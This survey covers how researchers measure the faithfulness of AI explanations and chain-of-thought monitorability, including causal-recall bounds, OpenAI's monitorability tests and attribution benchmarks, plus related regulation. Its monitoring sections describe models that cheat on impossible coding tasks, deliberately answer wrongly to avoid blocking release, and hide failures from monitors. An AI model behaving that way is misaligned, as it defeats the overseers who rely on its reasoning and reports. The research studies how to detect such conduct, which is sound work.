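Angdembay and colleagues tested a score that measures how much the probability of the answer changes when a step is missing. It tended to rank the texts in the opposite order to the human labels, with a result of 0.349 where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers suggest that a model that has truly solved a problem can recover from a missing step, while a missing step more easily disrupts a text written to justify a fixed answer.

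Small technical choices can also shift results by more than the sampling error. On a news classification task, the program that extracted Claude Opus's answers at first picked up category names the model had mentioned only in passing. Correcting the program lowered the measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

Before the interval could bound unfaithfulness, a tester would have to show that whenever an answer survives a deletion, the model had not used the deleted step. The tester could start by trying the method on texts in which one step contains information available nowhere else. High necessity scores would also need checking, because the invented trigonometry could score highly.

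### Comparing the text's logic with the model's predictions

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure faithfulness and efficiency together. A language model first maps which earlier steps logically support each step and the final answer. The researchers then measure how much the predictions of the model under test depend on the earlier steps. Let $D_1$ be the dependence on steps outside the logical support, and $D_2$ the dependence on steps inside it. The unfaithfulness score is

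$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

Suppose a solution counts the water cards in a deck, remarks that such puzzles often have an answer near one third, and then divides to get the answer. The division doesn't logically need the remark. If the remark still affects the model's prediction of the answer, that influence adds to $D_1$. Inefficiency is the share of the total dependence that is on steps that don't lead to the answer.

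For Qwen3-30B on a set of mathematics problems, the average unfaithfulness score was 17.65% with a standard error of 0.40 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 16.9% to 18.4%. To check the score, Liu and colleagues gave the model its own earlier answer, added that an expert considered it correct, and told the model not to mention this. The score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. When they secretly supplied an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole text rose from 17.7% to 18.9%, and on questions that combine several facts it rose from 26.0% to 32.8%. The score rose in each case, as it should, but the increases on the mathematics problems were small relative to the help the model received.

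The score is a share of the dependence between steps, so the interval doesn't mean that 17% or 18% of the texts are unfaithful. To turn the score into a rate of unfaithful texts, a tester would need a cut-off between faithful and unfaithful texts, tested on cases where the answer is known, and an error rate for the model that maps the logic. Liu and colleagues report that their conclusions hold with different mapping models, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the maps are correct.

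The tester would also have to account for influences that bypass the written steps. The calculation always includes the original question, so it counts only what the steps add. If a lending model bases its decision largely on an applicant's postcode in the question, neither $D_1$ nor $D_2$ includes the postcode's direct effect, and a tidy argument about income and debts could still score near zero.

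## Bounding how often a chain-of-thought reveals a real cause

Published rates of unfaithfulness depend on who judges the text, and they include some answers that would have changed by chance. Several research groups therefore test a narrower property called monitorability, which is whether a monitor, usually another language model, can detect a particular influence or behaviour from the chain-of-thought. Researchers have proved upper and lower limits on part of it.

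### From faithfulness to monitorability

A chain-of-thought can be monitorable without being completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it. Conversely, a faithful chain-of-thought written in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

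Monitorability is therefore a property of a model and a monitor together. The monitor's misses are part of what the tester wants to measure, whereas a judge's mistakes are a source of error in a faithfulness rate. The tester still needs to know whether the influence or behaviour was really there. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of test that OpenAI uses for this.

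Intervention tests run a model on the same question with and without a change to the input. The change may be a hint or something more realistic, such as restoring a missing section of a patient's records. A monitor then has to decide whether the change influenced the answer. Testers tell the monitor that the model saw the change even when it didn't, so the instructions don't reveal which runs included it.

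Process tests use problems with only a few known solution methods. In one problem, the model must find the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle), given its lifetime and the distance it travelled. Experts listed three methods, each with its own theorems. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should find one of these methods in the chain-of-thought. The tester learns little from a wrong answer, because the model may have used the right theorem and then made an arithmetic mistake.

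Outcome-property tests label the behaviour based on what the model did. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes all the checks anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

### How the score works

For outcome-property tests, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{true-positive rate} \times \text{true-negative rate}.$$

The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour in which the monitor raises a flag, and the true-negative rate is the share of cases without the behaviour in which it doesn't. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Process tests have no usable negative cases, so OpenAI sets their true-negative rate to 1.

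A more common measure, F1, combines the true-positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a monitor's true-positive and true-negative rates are both 99%. If half of 10,000 cases involve cheating, F1 is 0.99. If only 100 cases do, the monitor flags 99 of them along with 99 innocent cases, and F1 falls to 0.66. OpenAI's score is 0.98 in both cases. *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that the score is meant to separate how well a monitor detects misbehaviour from how often the model misbehaves.

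In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, monitors that saw only the chain-of-thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers. Longer texts were generally easier to monitor, and they saw no particular reason for worry in the trends up to then. Later assessments are less favourable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower chain-of-thought monitorability than for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from two proxies it calls imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor through their chain-of-thought as they become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

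### Outputs that would have occurred anyway

Calculating the true-positive rate requires knowing which individual answers the intervention caused, and an intervention test doesn't show this. Suppose a hint points to option B, and a model answers B in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% of runs without it. When a run with the hint ends in B, the hint may have caused the answer, or the model might have chosen B anyway. Because the model picks its words partly at random, a separate run without the hint doesn't show what this run would have produced without it.

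In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) define causal recall as the share of intervention-caused outputs in which the monitor detects the intervention's influence. An output counts as caused by the intervention if it occurs with the intervention and would not have occurred without it.

Let $p_1$ be the rate of the target output (here, answer B) with the intervention and $p_0$ the rate without it. Let $D$ be the observed detection rate, which is the share of target outputs under the intervention that the monitor flags. The smallest share of these outputs that the intervention can have caused is

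$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

This is because the target output occurs in a share $p_0$ of runs without the intervention, so at most that share of runs with the intervention would have produced it anyway. The intervention must therefore have caused the output in at least $p_1 - p_0$ of runs. The proof requires $p_1 > p_0$ and the same model, settings and monitor in both conditions.

Now let $\pi$ be the true share that the intervention caused, which is unknown but at least $R$. If $r$ is causal recall and $s$ is the detection rate among the other target outputs, then

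$$D = \pi r + (1-\pi)s.$$

The rate $s$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible recall, $D/\pi$, and setting it to 1 gives the lowest, $1-(1-D)/\pi$. As $\pi$ gets smaller, the first figure rises and the second falls, so the widest range comes from the smallest possible value, $\pi = R$. Since recall can't be below 0 or above 1, the result is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{D+R-1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{D}{R}\right).$$

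With $p_1 = 0.8$, $p_0 = 0.2$ and $D = 0.7$, $R$ is 0.75 and causal recall is between 0.60 and 0.93. In 1,000 runs with the hint, 800 end in B and the monitor flags 560 of these. The hint caused at least 600 of the 800 answers. If it caused exactly 600 and all the flags are on those answers, recall is 560/600, or 0.93. If 200 of the flags are instead on the other 200 answers, recall is 360/600, or 0.60.

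The upper limit is the true-positive rate that OpenAI uses in its score for intervention tests. Guan and colleagues chose it as a minimum criterion, under which a monitor gets a full score if it flags at least a share $R$ of the target outputs. In their example of a four-option question, $p_1$ is 0.85 and $p_0$ is 0.25, so flagging 71% is enough. Such a monitor's causal recall could be as low as 0.58, the lower limit. The criterion is very easy to meet when the intervention has little effect. If a hint raises the rate of answer B from 30% to 33%, a monitor gets a full score for flagging one B answer in eleven, though the lower limit on its causal recall is zero.

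Other work already uses the upper limit. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses it alone as the monitorability score, with no true-negative rate, so a monitor that flagged every output would score 1.

Guan, Xie and Baker published equivalent bounds in an OpenAI note, *Beyond g-mean²*, on 20 October 2026. Fu and colleagues say they derived theirs independently and that their code for the lower limit was public six days earlier.

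### Why more data does not close the interval

Unless one of the limits reaches 0 or 1, the width of the interval is

$$\frac{1-R}{R} = \frac{p_0}{p_1-p_0},$$

which is one third in the example. The sample size does not appear in this formula. With unlimited runs, the tester would know all three rates exactly but still not know which answers the hint had caused. Fu and colleagues prove that every value in the interval is compatible with the same observed rates. Like validity error, this uncertainty doesn't shrink as the sample grows, but here the tester can calculate how large it is.

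Assuming that a hint towards B never turns the model away from B would not change the interval. It would fix the number of caused answers at exactly 600 in the example, but the flags could still be distributed in either way. If the hint did turn the model away from B whenever it would otherwise have chosen B, all 800 answers would be caused and recall would be exactly 0.70.

The interval narrows to a single value when $p_0$ is zero, because the intervention then caused every target output and causal recall equals the observed detection rate. Testers can bring $p_0$ close to zero with open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. They can also turn off random word choice, as Young did in the hint tests, so that each question has one answer with the hint and one without. The result then describes the model under that setting, and people may use the model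 under a different one.

The interval also closes when the monitor flags every target output, but this can be misleading. Consider a monitor that flags every answer of B and nothing else. Its detection rate is 1, so both limits are 1, although it never looks for the cause. OpenAI's score for intervention tests partly penalises this, because it multiplies the upper limit by

$$\sqrt{\text{TNR}_1 \times \text{TNR}_0}.$$

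$\text{TNR}_1$ is the share of other answers that the monitor leaves unflagged when the hint is present, and $\text{TNR}_0$ is the share of all answers it leaves unflagged when the hint is absent. In the example, this monitor would wrongly flag the 20% of no-hint runs that end in B, yet still score 0.89. Fu and colleagues leave out $\text{TNR}_0$ because it hardly varied between their models, so in their version the monitor would score a perfect 1. Guan and colleagues guard against this problem with handwritten texts in which the model mentions the intervention but gives the target answer for another reason. Their monitor rarely flagged these texts.

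Causal recall also ignores influences that don't change the output. Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, but would have rejected them for their debts anyway. The decision would have been the same without the postcode, so the case doesn't count towards causal recall, even if the chain-of-thought omits the postcode. A faithful explanation should arguably mention it.

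### Adding the sampling error

The bounds apply to the true rates, but a tester has only estimates. The tester can allow for this by putting an exact interval around each of the three rates and using the least favourable combination. Both limits loosen as $R$ falls, so both use the low end for $p_1$ and the high end for $p_0$. For $D$, the lower limit uses the low end and the upper limit uses the high end. If each of these four ends has at most a 1.25% chance of being wrong, the whole range holds with at least 95% confidence.

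With 1,000 independent runs in each condition, the range in the example widens from 0.60–0.93 to about 0.52–1. With 100,000 runs it is about 0.59–0.94, and no larger sample could make it narrower than 0.60–0.93. The range is a valid guarantee about causal recall, but only for one question, one hint, one model and one monitor. To cover more questions, the tester would have to sample questions too.

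Actual tests use far fewer runs. Fu and colleagues sampled eight outputs per question in each condition and averaged the results over four evaluation seeds. If the target output never appears in eight runs without the intervention, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p_0$ is still 31%, so an interval that looks narrow may actually be wide.

Choosing the questions adds another error, because testers keep only those on which the intervention seems to have an effect, and with few runs some pass by luck. $R$ is too high on these questions, which makes the interval look narrower than it is. Guan and colleagues introduced a correction for the suite's partial release in April 2026. Of the 30 runs in each condition, they use 18 to decide whether the effect is clearly positive and compute the score from the other 12.

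The correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. In a test of whether a model deliberately gives wrong answers when good ones would prevent its release, monitorability had seemed to fall late in training. Most of the remaining questions showed hardly any effect, so the fall was largely noise. Fewer than 10% of the questions qualified after the correction, which OpenAI considers too few to report.

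### When training raises one limit and lowers the other

Fu and colleagues also trained three models to describe the role of interventions in their reasoning. They calculated two scores for each model by multiplying the upper and lower limits each by $\text{TNR}_1$. The upper score rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26.

The upper and lower scores can move in opposite directions on individual tasks. In one case, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B logic questions with a suggested answer and used GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor. After training, the upper score had risen by 12.45 points and the lower score had fallen by 6.22. A tester who looked only at the upper score would have reported a clear improvement.

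This can happen even if the monitor detects as much as before. Suppose $p_1$ stays at 0.8 and $D$ at 0.7, but training raises $p_0$ from 0.08 to 0.20 because the model now reaches the suggested answer more often by itself. $R$ then falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.93, and the lower limit falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

Reporting both scores shows which improvements are secure. These are the averages over 12 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, for reinforcement learning with the same monitor:

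| Model | Lower and upper score before | Lower and upper score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 36.6–45.8 | 61.6–76.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.4–75.9 | 83.1–83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3–73.5 | 68.4–74.3 |

The ranges don't overlap for the first two models, so barring sampling error, the average product of causal recall and $\text{TNR}_1$ must have risen. For Qwen3.5-9B, it could have risen by as much as 6.0 points or fallen by as much as 5.1. Fu and colleagues caution that higher scores don't establish better faithfulness. They also caution that higher scores don't establish higher causal recall, since $\text{TNR}_1$ may account for part of the gain.

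The reward is another reason for caution, because it could have taught the model to credit interventions that made no difference. The reward was highest when the model produced the target output and its reasoning credited the intervention, even if the model would have produced that output anyway. When Cheah and colleagues trained self-explanations, they avoided this problem by rewarding a mention of the inserted word only when that word had changed the answer.

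### Problems with the released evaluations

Outside researchers who ran some of the released tests in August 2026 found that few questions passed OpenAI's filter. With three DeepSeek models, 16% to 24% of the questions in two sets qualified on average, and only 3% to 5% in a third. Different questions qualify for different models, so a comparison between two models partly reflects the difference in questions. When Fu and colleagues compare a model before and after training, they avoid this problem by scoring it only on questions that qualify both times, though this leaves even fewer. OpenAI can reply that the filter is necessary because a score from questions without an effect would be meaningless.

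The critics also found that some of the supposedly impossible programming tasks can be solved. These tasks require a solution much shorter than a known one. For one problem, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but a model wrote a valid solution in 93. The test would label this as cheating, so a monitor that correctly found nothing wrong would be scored as wrong. Guan and colleagues had acknowledged that reliable labels are the main difficulty with outcome-property tests, and in all but one of these tests, the only misses they found seemed to come from wrong labels. The exception used tasks with broken tools or missing information, where some texts really did not reveal that the model was hiding its failure.

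A broader objection is that only outcome-property tests measure whether monitors catch harmful actions, while intervention tests measure how well a model communicates what affected its answer. Guan and colleagues expect harmless tests to remain useful because better-behaved models may misbehave too rarely to test directly, and they report correlations between the two kinds of result that give this some support. Intervention tests matter more for judging explanations, because they come closest to supplying a known cause of the answer.

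### Does successful monitoring show that the reasoning is faithful?

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. They illustrate this with two experiments.

In the first, a DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with the step of identifying a flaw. Suppressing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step reflects a real part of the computation, though the difference was borderline ($p = 0.051$). Three language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect, given the code, the reasoning, the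 model's answer and a reference answer. They were right 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

With 59 cases, the 95% interval for the judges' accuracy is about 30% to 56%, so we can't conclude that they were worse than this simple rule. But the experiment does show that monitoring can fail even when the monitor has relevant reasoning and a reference answer. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the judges, so a better monitor might have succeeded.

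The second experiment used hints from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones in a small set of cases, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. Li and colleagues don't conclude that the reasoning was unfaithful, since the mechanism may be spread across the network. A rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor. As with the monitor that flags every answer of B, this monitor's success is therefore not evidence that the chain-of-thought contributed anything.

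They propose that researchers state which property they are claiming, what material they examined, and which links between the computation, the text and the monitor's verdict they tested or assumed. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI already accept that the two properties are distinct. They care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, because they consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and difficult or impossible to measure. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to catch misbehaviour, but a bank has to give a rejected applicant the actual reasons for the decision. High causal recall for postcodes would help the bank find decisions that depended on a postcode, but would not show that the other stated reasons were accurate.

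## Why there is no agreed standard

Several official texts call for explanations of AI decisions, such as the reasons in a bank's rejection letters, but there is no agreed measure of how faithful those explanations are. Researchers' proposals for shared benchmarks and reporting rules haven't produced agreement either.

### What the official texts require

The clearest official definition of faithfulness comes from NIST, the US standards agency, which calls it "explanation accuracy". In the NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) propose that a system's explanations should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. They distinguish this from decision accuracy, for which researchers have standard measures, and write that metrics for explanation accuracy are still in development. They review published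 tests but don't choose one or set a threshold. They deliberately allow for different metrics, because a short explanation for a layperson omits details that an expert would need.

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification titled *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It classifies explanation methods and gives guidance on choosing among them, with about two pages on evaluating them. Its March 2025 draft defined "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions, so an explanation that merely repeats the decision would be perfectly accurate.

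The draft also let an explanation give either the basis for a decision or a "justification", which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. A letter citing only an applicant's debts could therefore count as an explanation even if the model rejected the applicant because of their postcode, as long as the debts would have been enough for a rejection.

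The EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, treats accuracy and explanations differently. Article 13, as given on the European Commission's *Article 13* page (current to 27 July 2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's level of accuracy, "including its metrics". The provider must describe the system's ability to help explain its outputs only "where applicable", and the article mentions no metric for this. The Commission's *Article 86* page gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article defines faithfulness, prescribes a test for it or sets a threshold.

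Article 13 doesn't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for another group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. One reason stated in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards were being prepared late.

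The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, and the postponement described in the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* covers a different chapter of the Act. But that chapter contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants may have to wait until December 2027 to use the right.

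The missing technical standards are known as harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the law. The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers how companies manage quality, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect in October 2026. A standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is being prepared. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says it will contain terminology, requirements and guidance.

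In its request for the standards, the European Commission ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15. A finished transparency standard could therefore help a provider comply with Article 13, but following it would not create a presumption that a bank's explanation to an applicant meets Article 86.

### Benchmarks and their metrics

Researchers have tried to make explanation methods comparable by testing them all on the same models. OpenXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues released in 2022, provides datasets, trained models and code for scoring the faithfulness, stability and fairness of attributions. Some of its faithfulness scores compare an attribution with the coefficients of a logistic regression, using measures that Krishna and colleagues devised for comparing methods. Others measure how much the prediction changes when the tester alters features the attribution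 ranks important or unimportant.

The coefficients describe a logistic regression completely, but they are not the only correct way to rank its features. Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of default (a transformed probability) as

$$2 \times \text{debts} + 1 \times \text{missed payments} + \text{constant},$$

with both features in standardized units. An applicant is 0.5 units above average in debts and 3 units above average in missed payments. Debts have the larger coefficient. But compared with an average applicant, debts add only 2 × 0.5 = 1 to this applicant's log-odds, while missed payments add 3.

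The plain gradient ranks debts first, as the coefficients do. Exact Shapley values for the log-odds, with the average applicant as the baseline, rank missed payments first. A benchmark that treats the coefficients as the correct answer would give the gradient a perfect ranking score and the Shapley values a lower one, although both are right. For a rejection letter, missed payments are arguably the better principal reason, because they did more to raise this applicant's estimated risk.

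Tests that alter the features don't settle which one matters more, because the result depends on how the tester alters them. Debts have the larger effect if the tester raises each feature by the same small amount, but missed payments have the larger effect if the tester returns each feature to its average.

Conflicts like this also occur in published experiments. Sarpong and Commey describe a study in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and one metric often gave its lowest rank to the method that another ranked highest. Some metrics' scores also depended strongly on settings whose influence their inventors had not documented.

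A single metric can even reverse its own ranking when the settings change. Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of changing the input. If the tester subtracts $I_i$ from each feature $i$, and $\phi_i$ is that feature's attribution, infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i I_i \phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Lower values are better, and the tester chooses the distribution of changes to average over. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the gradient gives each feature a score of 1, and the Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each feature 1/2.

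| Features the tester sets to zero | Actual drop in output | Drop predicted by the gradient | Drop predicted by Shapley values | Infidelity: gradient | Infidelity: Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A tester will find the gradient perfectly faithful and prefer it to the Shapley values when removing one feature at a time, but will reach the opposite conclusion when removing both together.

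### The reporting checklist of July 2026

Sarpong and Commey don't try to get researchers to agree on one set of choices. They ask every study that relies on attributions to disclose its own. Their checklist has ten items, shown here with invented entries for a bank that explains its loan decisions with SHAP:

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training context and the output explained | Decision-tree model trained on past loans; log-odds of default |
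| R2 | Features, their grouping and how scores are displayed | 20 columns of application data; four highest scores shown |
| R3 | Baseline | 1,000 approved applicants |
| R4 | What replaces a missing feature | Values from those applicants, whatever the other features are |
| R5 | Path, feature combinations or sampling design | All combinations, with an exact algorithm for trees |
| R6 | Axioms that hold and axioms that don't | Scores sum to the output minus the average baseline output |
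| R7 | Approximation error and randomness | No approximation error for this baseline |
| R8 | Sanity check | Scores changed after retraining on shuffled labels |
| R9 | A faithfulness metric and a stability metric | Drop in output after replacing the top four features; change in scores after small changes to the input |
| R10 | Known failure modes that may apply | Income and loan amount are correlated |

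The sanity check in R8 tests whether an attribution depends on what the model has learned. The tester randomizes the model's weights or trains the model on shuffled labels, then checks whether the attribution changes. If it doesn't change, it can't describe what the model learned, but an attribution that passes this test may still be wrong.

A reader who had these entries for two conflicting explanations could often see why they differ. The checklist doesn't show whether either explanation is good enough for a rejection letter, because it sets no minimum score. Sarpong and Commey recommend testing a method with several metrics and reporting where the metrics disagree, yet R9 requires only one faithfulness metric, which the researchers choose themselves. The checklist has no item for a confidence interval around that metric. It also covers only attributions, though published rates for chain-of-thought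 depend just as much on unstated choices, such as who judges the text.

### Why accuracy is easier to standardize

Predictions can also be scored by different measures, which may rank the same models differently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers will default. Model A predicts that everyone will repay and is right 900 times. Model B catches 80 of the defaults but wrongly flags 150 borrowers who would repay, so it is right 830 times. Model A is more accurate even though it catches no defaults.

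Both figures come from the same comparison of predictions with outcomes, so anyone with the counts can calculate whichever measure they prefer. The bank can also settle the choice by deciding what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed default costs ten times as much as wrongly flagging a good borrower, Model A's mistakes cost 1,000 units and Model B's cost 350.

Faithfulness metrics are not calculated from a shared set of counts. One test deletes features, another compares attribution scores with the model's coefficients, and a third retrains the model without the highest-ranked features. Each does something different to the model and collects new data, so nobody can calculate one test's result from another's. The retraining test can also show no loss of accuracy when it removes a feature that the original model relied on. If two columns contain the same numbers and the model uses only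 one, a model retrained without that column can use the other.

We lack labels for the true reasons to compare explanations against, but the more basic obstacle is that an explanation could legitimately report any of several quantities. In the logistic regression, we know everything about the model and can still rank its two features in either order. Someone labeling the more important feature would first have to choose between sensitivity and contribution relative to an average applicant. Planted features avoid this choice only because the tester arranges for a single cue to determine the answer.

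Masking and the choice of data distribution add to this obstacle, because changing the baseline changes the quantity that a method calculates. People could agree on these settings for one kind of data, and conventions seem to be forming. Sarpong and Commey regard a baseline of zero as almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. For tables, the default they recommend is SHAP values that fill in missing features without regard to the others. But agreeing on this default wouldn't stop it from producing unrealistic applicants when features are correlated.

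Metrics conflict mostly because of these choices, so new metrics alone are unlikely to resolve the conflicts. The conflicts still make agreement harder, because researchers can cite good scores for competing methods.

### Different users and interested providers

People also want explanations for different purposes. The ISO/IEC specification lists ten groups interested in them, including developers, auditors and people affected by decisions. A developer may want to find a fault in the model. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations under Article 86 to help people challenge decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to understand, and that a doctor may notice flaws in a medical explanation that convinces a patient.

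These differences are a good reason to test different things, but they don't make faithfulness subjective. Once the developer or the applicant asks a precise question, an answer can be right or wrong about the model. For example, a bank can simplify a letter for a layperson without citing a reason that played no part in the decision.

More troublingly, providers can have a reason to prefer an explanation that hides a model's unfairness, and they usually choose the explanation method themselves. Phillips and colleagues describe research showing how this freedom could be abused through fairwashing, in which a developer builds simple models that closely imitate an unfair model but appear much fairer. Suppose a bank's model rejects 5% of applicants only because of their postcode. A simple set of rules that leaves out the postcode could match the model on the other 95% of decisions, and the bank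 could present this 95% match as evidence that the rules are faithful.

This research shows that companies could exploit the lack of a standard, but it doesn't show that they caused it. Academic researchers with nothing to sell also disagree about metrics. The risk of abuse is still a strong reason for someone other than the provider to choose the test.

### Proposals for a standard

A regulator could require one common metric, for example the drop in output when the four stated reasons are replaced according to a fixed rule. Results from different banks would then be comparable, and a confidence interval would mean the same thing everywhere. Banks could also no longer search for a favourable test. If a worthless method had a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing at least one would be

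$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The main drawback is that the chosen metric's weaknesses would affect every bank, and banks would have a reason to exploit them. For example, the nearly constant grid heatmaps that Anani and colleagues found would score well on a deletion test.

Task-specific tests depend on what the reader will do with the explanation. Suppose a letter cites high debts, and the applicant wants to know whether reducing them to a stated amount would change the decision. The bank can run the model again with the lower debts and record whether the letter led the applicant to expect the right result. The model's decision is the label, so 1,000 randomly chosen letters would give an exact interval for how often such expectations are right. Phillips and colleagues accept different metrics for different audiences, which allows this approach.

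But a good result on a test designed for one use would cover only that use. A letter explaining a loan decision could perfectly predict the effect of lower debts yet leave out the influence of the applicant's postcode. Somebody would have to design a separate test for discrimination, and results from different uses would not be comparable. Even one family of tests can take a lot of work. OpenAI had to correct how it selected questions for its released monitorability evaluations, and critics found wrong labels in them.

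A regulator could turn something like Sarpong and Commey's checklist into a mandatory reporting rule without anyone agreeing on the right quantity, but a fully documented explanation can still be a bad one. A regulator could also ask for ranges. For the applicant in the logistic regression, the bank would report that debts and missed payments each rank first or second, depending on whether the ranking uses coefficients or contributions relative to the average applicant. This would stop the bank from presenting one ranking as the only possible answer, but the applicant would get an ambiguous letter, and the range would cover only the settings the bank had tried.

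The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched everything an opaque model computes could replace the model, and any other explanation must be wrong about the model for some inputs. With a readable model, the bank and the applicant can both follow the calculation that produced the decision, so they don't need a proxy for faithfulness.

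The evidence on whether readable models are less accurate, the usual objection to them, varies from task to task. Phillips and colleagues report that Rudin disputes the objection, holding that in many cases a readable model loses no accuracy. In the experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, neural networks were more accurate than linear models on all three datasets, although linear models are only one kind of readable model. A bank can estimate how switching to a readable model would affect accuracy by testing both models on the same held-out applicants and calculating an ordinary confidence interval for the difference.

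The approach is much less helpful for language models because nobody has a readable model that can do the same work. Publishing a large network's parameters would not make it readable. The ISO/IEC draft counts a model as inherently interpretable only if people can understand its structure, and notes that they usually can't when it has millions of parameters.

Even a readable model leaves some choices open. The logistic regression with two features is about as readable as a model can be, yet the bank must still decide whether to list debts or missed payments first in its letter. But the bank can print the whole formula next to its answer, so the applicant can check both rankings with a calculator.
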